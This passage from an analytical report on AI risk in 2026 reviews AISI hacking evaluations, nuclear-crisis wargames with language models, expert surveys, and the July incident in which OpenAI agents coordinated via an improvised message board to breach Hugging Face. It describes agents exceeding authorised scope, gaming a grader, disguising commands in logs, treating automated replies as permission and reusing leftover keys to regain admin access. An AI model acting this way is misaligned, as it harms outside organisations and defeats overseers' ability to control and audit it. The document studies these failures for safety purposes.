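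The participants' own impressions were a poor guide to how much AI helped. Over the weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, which have an interest in a finding that their products don't help people make viruses. But the funding is only a minor concern, because the researchers registered their main outcome in advance and analysed the data blind.

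This result weakens one reason for ranking misuse first, the risk of engineered pandemics. The best experiment on the question came close to a null result, even though its organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real novice would have to find. It is weak evidence about trained people, though, such as the working biologists in Anthropic's September report. The models it tested are also old by now. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has overtaken PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons. Hong and colleagues found that such tests can greatly overstate how much a model helps a beginner at the bench, but that gap may have narrowed since 2025. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with current models before it could do much to reassure a government.

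### Attacks on simulated networks

The evidence that AI can do damage is much stronger for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks and lets a model try to break through them without human help. One of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps and ends with data theft. Bansal's *Frontier LLMs Now Autonomously Breach Corporate Networks in AISI Cyber Tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both completed it in spring 2026, which no AI system had done before.

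The success rates are less certain. The website Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 out of 10 attempts in April and 6 out of 10 in a later round, and that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 out of 10, but it could not open AISI's own page to check these figures. The rates also depend on how much computing the testers use. According to a summary of the April results, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), performance was still improving at the largest amount of computing that AISI tried.

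That network was an easy target, with nobody defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

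Mathur also reports, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, that the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it could finish, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so the true rate on this network is probably higher than 78%.

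Mathur also reports that AISI mistakenly gave the models more access to the internal network at the start of the test than it had intended, although they still had no passwords. Breaking in from outside might have been much harder. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

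Switching off the safeguards makes the test unrealistic for someone who uses OpenAI's public service. The test is more realistic for open-weight models, because people who download them can remove the safeguards. AISI found that one open-weight model trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, slightly more than Epoch's estimate of the general lag. If that gap holds, an open model might solve Zero Energy in the first half of 2027.

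The network tests measure hacking ability, which an agent needs whether a criminal is using it or it is breaking into a network against its operator's wishes. Better hacking skills therefore make both misuse and unauthorized action more dangerous, and these tests give no reason to rank one above the other.

### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Language models play national leaders in the experiments on interstate competition. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash command rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

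At least one side made nuclear threats or similar signals in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield) in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule Payne had added to imitate accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

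This fits earlier work. As Payne describes it, a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simpler simulated conflicts. Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, found that models were more aggressive than national security experts who faced the same crisis between the United States and China. Payne's games had no human players, so they don't show whether people with the same briefs would have been more careful.

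Some of the escalation seems to come from the models themselves, because they differed from one another. Claude threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64% of its games but never launched them. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time, while the other two models did so about three quarters of the time.

The scenario probably matters at least as much. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline, presumably one game in six, and in every game with one. Payne calls this a transformation, but he wrote the deadlines into particular stories and accepts that he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

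The briefs also pushed the models toward aggression. Claude justified a bold opening move by saying that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Gemini praised its own unpredictability, but it may have been playing its part, since the brief described its leader as unpredictable. The games also rewarded aggression. Each one ended with a winner, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models while it was showing restraint. A model that had learned only that leaders in such stories try to win might behave similarly.

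The games are reasonable evidence that these models will escalate when the situation seems to require it, but weak evidence that they generally favour war. A better-controlled experiment would run the same crisis with and without a deadline and give human players the same briefs. Even so, the change in GPT-5.2 is a practical problem for any government that wants AI advice, because a model that looks cautious in a test without time pressure could give very different advice in a real crisis, when time is short.

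The games also give a model the role of national leader, which no government is known to have done. An officer who gets aggressive advice from a model can ignore it, so the rate of escalation in these games can't be taken as the rate in real crises. If a government did escalate on such advice, a state-centred analyst could reasonably count the result as interstate competition, but would still have to explain why the model gave the advice. The aims of the two governments might not be a sufficient explanation.

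### Attacks on targets outside the exercise

AISI's test of disobedience gives a model a hacking exercise, tells it which machines it may attack and leaves open what looks like an internet connection. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) used 100 AI-written scenarios, each starting after many failed attempts at the exercise. Other AI models simulated the network, the internet and the people on it, so the model could not reach any real system. The researchers counted the runs in which the model went beyond the permitted machines and tried to plant malicious code in software that other people maintain.

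Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the figures describe what the model attempts, not what would get through in normal use. However, some runs ended before the model had finished trying, so a longer test might have produced higher rates.

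The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. The standard instructions listed the permitted machines but didn't mention the internet. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often and added one sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool can blame most of the misbehaviour on the operator's vague instructions, and I think that is largely right for this test. But Astra still carried out full attacks in about 8% of runs with the clearer instructions, and few people would accept that rate from an employee given the same instructions.

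In those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs, and each time a standard automated message told it to use its best judgement. It treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after writing that the message was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. An operator who lets a script answer such requests has given up much of their control before the agent does anything wrong. Barrett and colleagues would call this passive loss of control.

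In November, AISI published results for eight models in the same simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also reports the main reason each model gave for stopping short of an attack, and how often it wrote that the results it was getting were fake.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for stopping short | Runs in which it called the results fake |
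|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
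| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

A low rate doesn't always mean that a model is obedient. GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, but mostly because it ran into practical obstacles or expected to, so a more skilled model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. That could partly explain why the rate rose with each newer OpenAI model. Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell after Mythos 5, one of the two models that the American government had withdrawn in June. So disobedience does not simply increase with ability, and a developer may be able to reduce it.

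Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed, in simulation, a July evaluation in which Mythos 5 had targeted a real person. They edited the model's working notes to include facts showing that the target was a real outsider. With enough of these facts in its notes, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet when it resumed the task with all 16 facts, it attacked in every run they observed. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

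Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. This undermines the common check of asking a model what it would do. The main weakness is that the added facts and the instruction were in the model's own notes, whereas an operator would normally put them in the task. The evidence also comes only from hacking exercises, where the goal is to break into systems, so the same models might behave much better when booking flights or writing reports.

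### Models that recognise a test

Tests can overstate the risk if a model detects that its targets are fake and attacks more freely than it would in reality. They can also understate the risk if the model behaves better than usual because it detects that its obedience is being checked.

The first distortion may affect Astra's result. In 89% of runs, Astra wrote that its results were fake, and it sometimes used this to justify attacking. But Souly and colleagues note that it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its evidence for a simulation was also wrong. For example, it once declared a string of characters fake because it was one character too short, when the string was the right length. Astra's belief that nothing was real may therefore have been partly an excuse, although nobody can yet tell how much of its behaviour the belief explains.

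The improvement in Anthropic's models may be distorted in the opposite way. In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its obedience was being tested, while the newer models did so much more often. So Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether the newer models are more obedient, better at spotting the test, or both.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can grow during training. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that in one of OpenAI's training runs in 2025, the share of cases in which the model showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Figures like this usually rely on what a model writes in its reasoning, so they miss any awareness that it doesn't write down. Bengio and colleagues now list among their research priorities tests that still work when a model recognises them. Until such tests exist, a good result from a model that often recognises tests deserves less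 trust than the same result from one that doesn't.

### How test rates relate to rates in use

OpenAI's own tests rank its models the other way round. In Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, OpenAI wrote that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports results from a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI. Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour 34 times, about once per 1,600 tasks, and Sol 73 times, about once per 740. The flagged cases included reading private messages and bypassing a safeguard on live software.

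OpenAI has an interest in such a result, but both findings could be correct. OpenAI's tasks were mostly ordinary work, while AISI designed its scenarios to bring out one kind of misbehaviour. Astra may misbehave less often than Sol on ordinary work and more often when it is stuck on a hard problem and has an open connection.

A rough formula shows why AISI's figure alone can't say how often attacks would happen. If people give a model N tasks a day, a share q of those tasks resemble the test, and the model misbehaves in a share r of them, then the expected number of attempts a day is

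N × q × r.

With illustrative values of a million for N and 29.2% for r, there would be about 3 attempts a day if one task in 100,000 resembled the test, and about 290 if one in 1,000 did. AISI's test estimates r, with the distortions already described, but nobody has published a good estimate of q. Safeguards would stop some of these attempts, reducing the harm by an unknown amount. The misuse tests have the same problem, because they can show that a model is able to break into a network but don't measure how many criminals will ask it to.

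None of these experiments could have produced a loss of control, because the researchers could end each simulation at any time. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, point out that loss of control is fully observable only after it has happened. They try to predict it by scoring models on three factors: motives that conflict with what people want, the ability to do harm, and the ability to avoid detection. Across 13 models, the combined score correlated at 0.84 with how often the models failed in 400 simulated cases.

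That correlation is partly built in, because Huang and colleagues constructed each simulated case from the same ingredients they scored. At the level of individual models and scenarios, it drops to 0.57, a correlation that accounts for about a third of the variation. A high score is a good reason to watch a model more closely, but it can't be converted into a yearly probability like the ones in the earlier table of quiet years.

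## Reports of AI agents acting outside their instructions in 2026

In 2026 some AI agents broke into real networks that belonged to other people. The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI published a technical report on it on 26 August, and three outside investigators published their own report the same day. Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

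### What happened in July

The agents' tasks came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. An agent had to use one named software flaw to obtain a flag, a secret string that proves the hack worked. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the instructions allowed no other method and warned that an agent would fail if it used one. Each agent was also supposed to work alone.

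OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. Many could not complete their task because the flaw named in it could not lead to the flag. On the evening of 8 July, one of these agents left a request for help in a service that supplied software packages to all of them, and others found it and replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and a few others signed their messages cryptographically so that the rest could check who had sent them.

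Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without hacking anything, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would read their logs and fail any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to fool this grader, although OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check.

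That search led them to Hugging Face, which hosts data from similar tests. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' working logins and posted them on the board. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI says they ran code on 41 production servers, took credentials, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with public models. OpenAI's list is longer, probably because it came later and drew on the agents' own logs.

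### Why the agents joined in

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack during the busiest hour. Agents could have several reasons, and 97 mentioned learning about the grader, 89 finding solutions or other agents' records, 66 obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 helping other agents. Learning about the grader was the main reason for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30. The attack therefore seems to have been mainly an attempt to understand the grader and secondarily an attempt to steal answers.

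The agents had read their permissions correctly. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few held back. One refused to take part, and another gave up a plan to email a dataset's owner after a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person). Three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

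These findings about motive are less certain than the dates and numbers. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long logs, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on that same model, and the rest on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Wijk and colleagues noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose log it was reading, and they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also chose the dates that the inquiry covered, and the two sides agreed not to cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

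### Who noticed and who stopped it

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and shut the agents out on 13 July, without knowing whose they were. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's own research network triggered an alarm. Staff investigating the alarm found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they connected the two events. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

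The attack had mostly subsided before Hugging Face acted. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process ended them, but don't know which one. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so it can't have stopped them in response. The worst phase therefore seems to have ended partly by luck.

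Once OpenAI knew, it acted fast. Early on 20 July its staff disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of research models. On 29 July they found another version of the model and shut that down too. OpenAI could shut down its models, but for a few days it lacked a complete list of them.

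### Other cases

The July attack was one of a series of incidents at OpenAI, and Anthropic has had incidents too. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) describes an agent that got past a filter on its internet access in September and sent queries to an outside chatbot.

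| Operator and date | Setting | Instruction | Time to detection | Who contained it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | Training | Ordinary tasks, such as completing a spreadsheet | About two weeks, with no action | OpenAI, when it rebuilt the package service in July | Agents used other people's exposed Hugging Face logins |
| OpenAI, 26 June to 5 July | Hacking test | Exploit one named flaw | One day, but staff let the test continue | OpenAI | Outage of an internal service |
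| OpenAI, 8 to 13 July | Hacking test, safeguards off | Exploit one named flaw | Hugging Face about two days, OpenAI nine | Hugging Face, after many agents had stopped for unknown reasons | 41 servers compromised, credentials and private data taken |
| OpenAI, 13 to 19 July | Hacking tests | Exploit one named flaw | Up to six days | OpenAI | Agents gained administrator control of a research cluster |
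| Anthropic, from April | Misconfigured hacking tests | A hacking exercise | At most four months | Anthropic | Three organisations breached, malicious package ran on 15 systems |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training | A task with filtered internet access | At most five days | OpenAI | Queries to an outside chatbot |

Wijk and colleagues add that agents built on other companies' models have also set up improvised message boards, and they cite an incident report from AISI's hacking tests. So the behaviour is probably not limited to OpenAI's models.

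Companies choose most of what the public learns about such events, since the law rarely requires disclosure. A company with good monitoring will also find more incidents than one with poor monitoring, so OpenAI's five entries in the table don't prove that its agents behave worse than others'. No operator in the table asked for the harm, and no rival state caused it, so these cases are hard to classify as misuse or interstate competition. They are also much smaller than the worst misuse cases, such as the Mexican breach, which exposed tax and patient records on a far larger scale than any incident in the table.

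### Poor engineering

The simplest reading is that the companies were careless, which fits the tool framing best and has a lot of evidence behind it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report as an account of signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which investigators traced to agents using the package service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the leaders handling the response had not understood what the message board meant.

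OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led it to act sooner. Stopping the test on 27 June would very probably have prevented the July attack. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for security professionals, draws familiar lessons from the case, such as isolating whatever executes code and limiting what each credential can do. It describes only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new. Anthropic's misconfigured tests also fit this reading.

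It accounts less well for what happened after the repair. OpenAI brought the rebuilt service online early on 6 July with the known holes closed. By the first minutes of 8 July agents had reached the internet again, and the next day they were getting past the network controls through a previously unreported flaw. Closing the known holes had therefore kept them off the internet for less than two days. Cutting the tests off from every outside connection would have worked better, as Khlaaf's comparison with nuclear plants suggests, and on 20 July OpenAI initially blocked all outbound traffic from the research environment.

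The September incident tests this reading because OpenAI had already been warned. It had spent two months strengthening its controls, and an agent still found a way past one of them. Someone who blames engineering can rightly answer that the agent still had a connection, even if it was filtered. But an agent that can't reach anything is of little use, so companies will keep connecting their agents and having to guess which connections are safe.

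### Pursuing a score by unintended means

OpenAI mainly attributes the agents' behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model is rewarded in training for a certain result and learns to produce it in ways nobody intended. OpenAI found examples in its training records. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place that held the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Probing of this kind became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model.

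If agents cheat to get a score, they should do so mostly when they can't get it honestly. Blaming the engineering doesn't lead to this prediction, which matches what OpenAI found. Before the incident, none of its models had solved any of 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These tasks were 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The incidents in May also began with blocked tasks. One agent needed files from online folders that it couldn't open, and another needed a missing protein database. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which fits a system that was looking for something and found servers in the way.

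Some of the agents' behaviour is harder to explain as an attempt to raise their own scores. Several agreed to crash or end their own runs so that others could learn how the grader worked. Most of them had already seen the flag and wrote that their own score was probably lost, so they had little to lose. But one agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then gave in to pressure from the others and agreed to end its run. Others spent time on access and credentials that might be useful to the group but had no clear link to their own tasks. OpenAI attributes part of this to training in which agents earn rewards by working together, which is plausible. If so, "pursuing a score" describes how the behaviour arose better than it predicts what a group of agents will do next.

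### An early form of loss of control

On the third reading, the same facts are a small example of what critics of the state-centred view fear. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the event a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last.

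From 8 to 19 July, agents pursued a project that nobody at OpenAI had set and took instructions from one another, and no human corrected them. They also worked on falsifying records of what they did. In at least 7% of the logs, Wijk and colleagues found commands that an agent had disguised. All of these were small, obvious tests, apparently aimed at the automated grader, but companies rely on the same kind of record when they investigate.

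The most worrying detail for this reading is from 19 July, when agents running on a different, separately trained internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have removed this material, and any later agent that found it could continue where they had stopped.

However, the agents did very little to keep themselves running. When Hugging Face cancelled their stolen credentials, some waited for the service to recover and one posted a note telling the others that a login had stopped working. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reasoned about hiding from humans only rarely and weakly. No one has reported an agent that resisted OpenAI's shutdown. The July events were not a loss of control under the Singapore definition, which requires that there be no clear way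 to regain control. Under the European code they arguably were for eleven days, because OpenAI could not reliably direct agents whose activity it had not understood.

The three readings mostly answer different questions. Carelessness explains why nothing stopped the agents, training explains why they behaved as they did, and "loss of control" describes OpenAI's position while it was unaware of their behaviour. A defender of the state-centred view can accept the first two without giving up much. The third is harder to accept because OpenAI was in that position even though it kept full legal authority over its models.

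### The sceptics' case

One of the better sceptical essays, published in Breakthrough Journal, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Its two authors come from debates about environmental risk and claim no expertise in AI. Training had taught the models to cheat by rewarding them for it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured enclosure, with the usual safeguards switched off. The essay points out that every high-profile incident came from a setting built to test a model's limits, much as test pilots push a prototype aircraft until something fails. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and argues that talk of rogue agents distracts from what people will deliberately do with AI.

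OpenAI's experiments support part of this. After the incident, it measured how often its agents compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software its customers use. The company has an interest in this result and describes some of the work as preliminary, but a difference that large is unlikely to be a measurement error.

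The claim about test settings is slightly too strong. The agents in May were working on spreadsheets and looking up proteins in ordinary training runs, and the September incident also happened in training. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack, was already on sale, although its safeguards against hacking were off. The comparison with test flights also works against the sceptics in one respect, because test pilots fly over empty ground, whereas these tests damaged an outside company that had not agreed to take part.

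Volition matters less than the Breakthrough Journal essay suggests. People can lose control of software that has no intentions, as the Morris worm showed in 1988, and Hugging Face had to replace its credentials regardless of what was happening inside the model. The essay accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. According to the essay, OpenAI rewarded behaviour it had not meant to reward, failed to notice, and then gave the resulting model tools, which is also a good description of how a company loses control.

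Another objection in the essay is that "misalignment" is incoherent because people apply it both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys an order not to hack. This is a reasonable complaint about the word, but it doesn't affect the cases in the table, which require only that an agent did something its operator forbade or never permitted.

### How many runs went well

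For most of these cases, nobody outside the companies can calculate a failure rate, because they don't know how many agents were running. The July case allows a rough estimate. OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents, which could mean anything from 20,000 to nearly 100,000, and about 1,200 of them used the message board, or between 1.2% and 6%. The agents were taking a hacking test in which a large share of the tasks may have been impossible, so we can infer almost nothing from this rate about agents doing ordinary work.

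If a hundredfold reduction like the one OpenAI measured also applied to using the board, about 12 agents would have used it instead of 1,200. This would help a great deal, since much of what the agents achieved depended on their numbers. But the harm would not necessarily fall a hundredfold, because a single agent both found the logins for Hugging Face and discovered the first way into its servers. When one agent can share a success with all the others, the number of agents running matters as much as the rate at which each one misbehaves.

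### The companies' pauses

Both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

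After the September incident, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) links the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer, and reports that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

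These decisions are good evidence for the control premise, because the companies were able to stop and their models did nothing to prevent it. They are also evidence that the companies did not trust their own controls, since a developer sure of its enclosures would not have needed to take tools away from all of its strongest models. A company might also pause to please regulators or the public, but holding back a finished model is expensive, which makes it easier to believe that the companies doubted their controls.

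A pause can also make safety problems harder to find. Anthropic's halt stopped some of the tests that show what a model can do, and most of these incidents came to light in tests. An agent without tools can't break into anything, but customers pay for agents because they can use tools, so a company can withdraw the tools only for a while. OpenAI has therefore changed its procedure as well as its software. When a monitor raises a severe alarm, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the work. On 27 June the staff on call had advised letting the test continue, and it ran for another week.

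## What surveys and expert panels say about the three dangers

Incident records and experiments can't show how likely a catastrophe is, so people who want to rank the dangers often ask experts. Most experts in the large surveys are AI researchers. Their answers are informative about misuse, harder to interpret on loss of control, and of little use on interstate competition.

### How AI researchers rank the dangers

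Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed people who published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. In October 2023 they wrote to 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They kept the invitation vague about the subject so that people already worried about AI would not be more likely to reply.

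The researchers asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Next came the manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers controlling their populations (73%) and worsening economic inequality (71%).

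Four of these five are mostly misuse, and none is a war between states or an AI system escaping control. One involves a state oppressing its own people, which is not rivalry between states. The ranking therefore supports the misuse half of the dominance claim.

However, Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario might worry people because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and their data can't show which. Deepfakes were already common in 2023. A respondent could be certain that deepfakes would do harm, give loss of control a 5% chance of ending civilisation, and still report more concern about deepfakes.

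Other answers fit the tool framing less well. About 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% that they would often surprise people. The median answer was below an even chance for only one of the question's 11 traits, taking actions to attain power. By July 2026 OpenAI's agents had shown the first two traits, and their seizure of administrator accounts was arguably a small case of seeking power.

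### A part larger than the whole

The same survey asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three wordings of the question. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, repeated it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

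| Survey | Cause of the catastrophe | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| 2023 | Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| 2023 | Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| 2024 | All three wordings together | 1,489 | 18.2% | 10% |

The 2023 means in the first and third rows can't be used to compare loss of control with everything else. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Yet the mean for loss of control was 3.2 points higher than the mean for AI advances in general. Subtracting the first from the second would give misuse and every other route a combined probability below zero.

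The gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the medians showed the same pattern in 2022. Nobody saw both questions, so no individual was inconsistent. A catastrophe is probably easier to imagine when the question names a mechanism. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether they had first seen examples of unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but their answers can't be divided into a share for misuse and a share for loss of control.

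The rise in the median between the two surveys is also less dramatic than it looks. On the general wording, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump when a few of them move from one round number to the next. The share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% in 2024.

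These numbers can still be set against the earlier table of quiet years, in which loss of control became the larger danger above an annual probability of 1 in 10,000. At a constant rate, a 5% chance within 100 years works out at

1 − 0.95^(1/100) ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000 a year, which is five times the break-even point. To get below that point, a respondent would have to put the risk over the whole century at less than about 1%. The harm figures behind the break-even point were invented, and this wording covers catastrophic misuse as well as loss of control. Even so, the typical AI researcher in 2023 was not confident that AI catastrophes are as improbable as the dominance claim needs them to be.

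### A small poll after the summer

Both surveys are older than the incidents of 2026. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after most of those incidents had become public. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most of the researchers still thought the major risks came from how people might use AI and from its effects on society.

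But 30.4% also found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and only 7.8% found it not at all plausible. With so few respondents, the 30.4% would have a margin of error of about 9 points even if the sample were random.

Almost 40% wanted developers to slow down work on the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping that work. Both figures may come from the same poll, with the second including people who wanted a complete stop, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which pace of progress would make people most optimistic, and 35% chose a slower one while 38% chose a faster one. The questions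 differ enough that the apparent change since then could come from the wording.

### What the panels concluded

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review that many governments support and more than 100 independent experts helped guide. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, the 2026 edition, published in February, concluded that current systems show early signs of some relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. The experts called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

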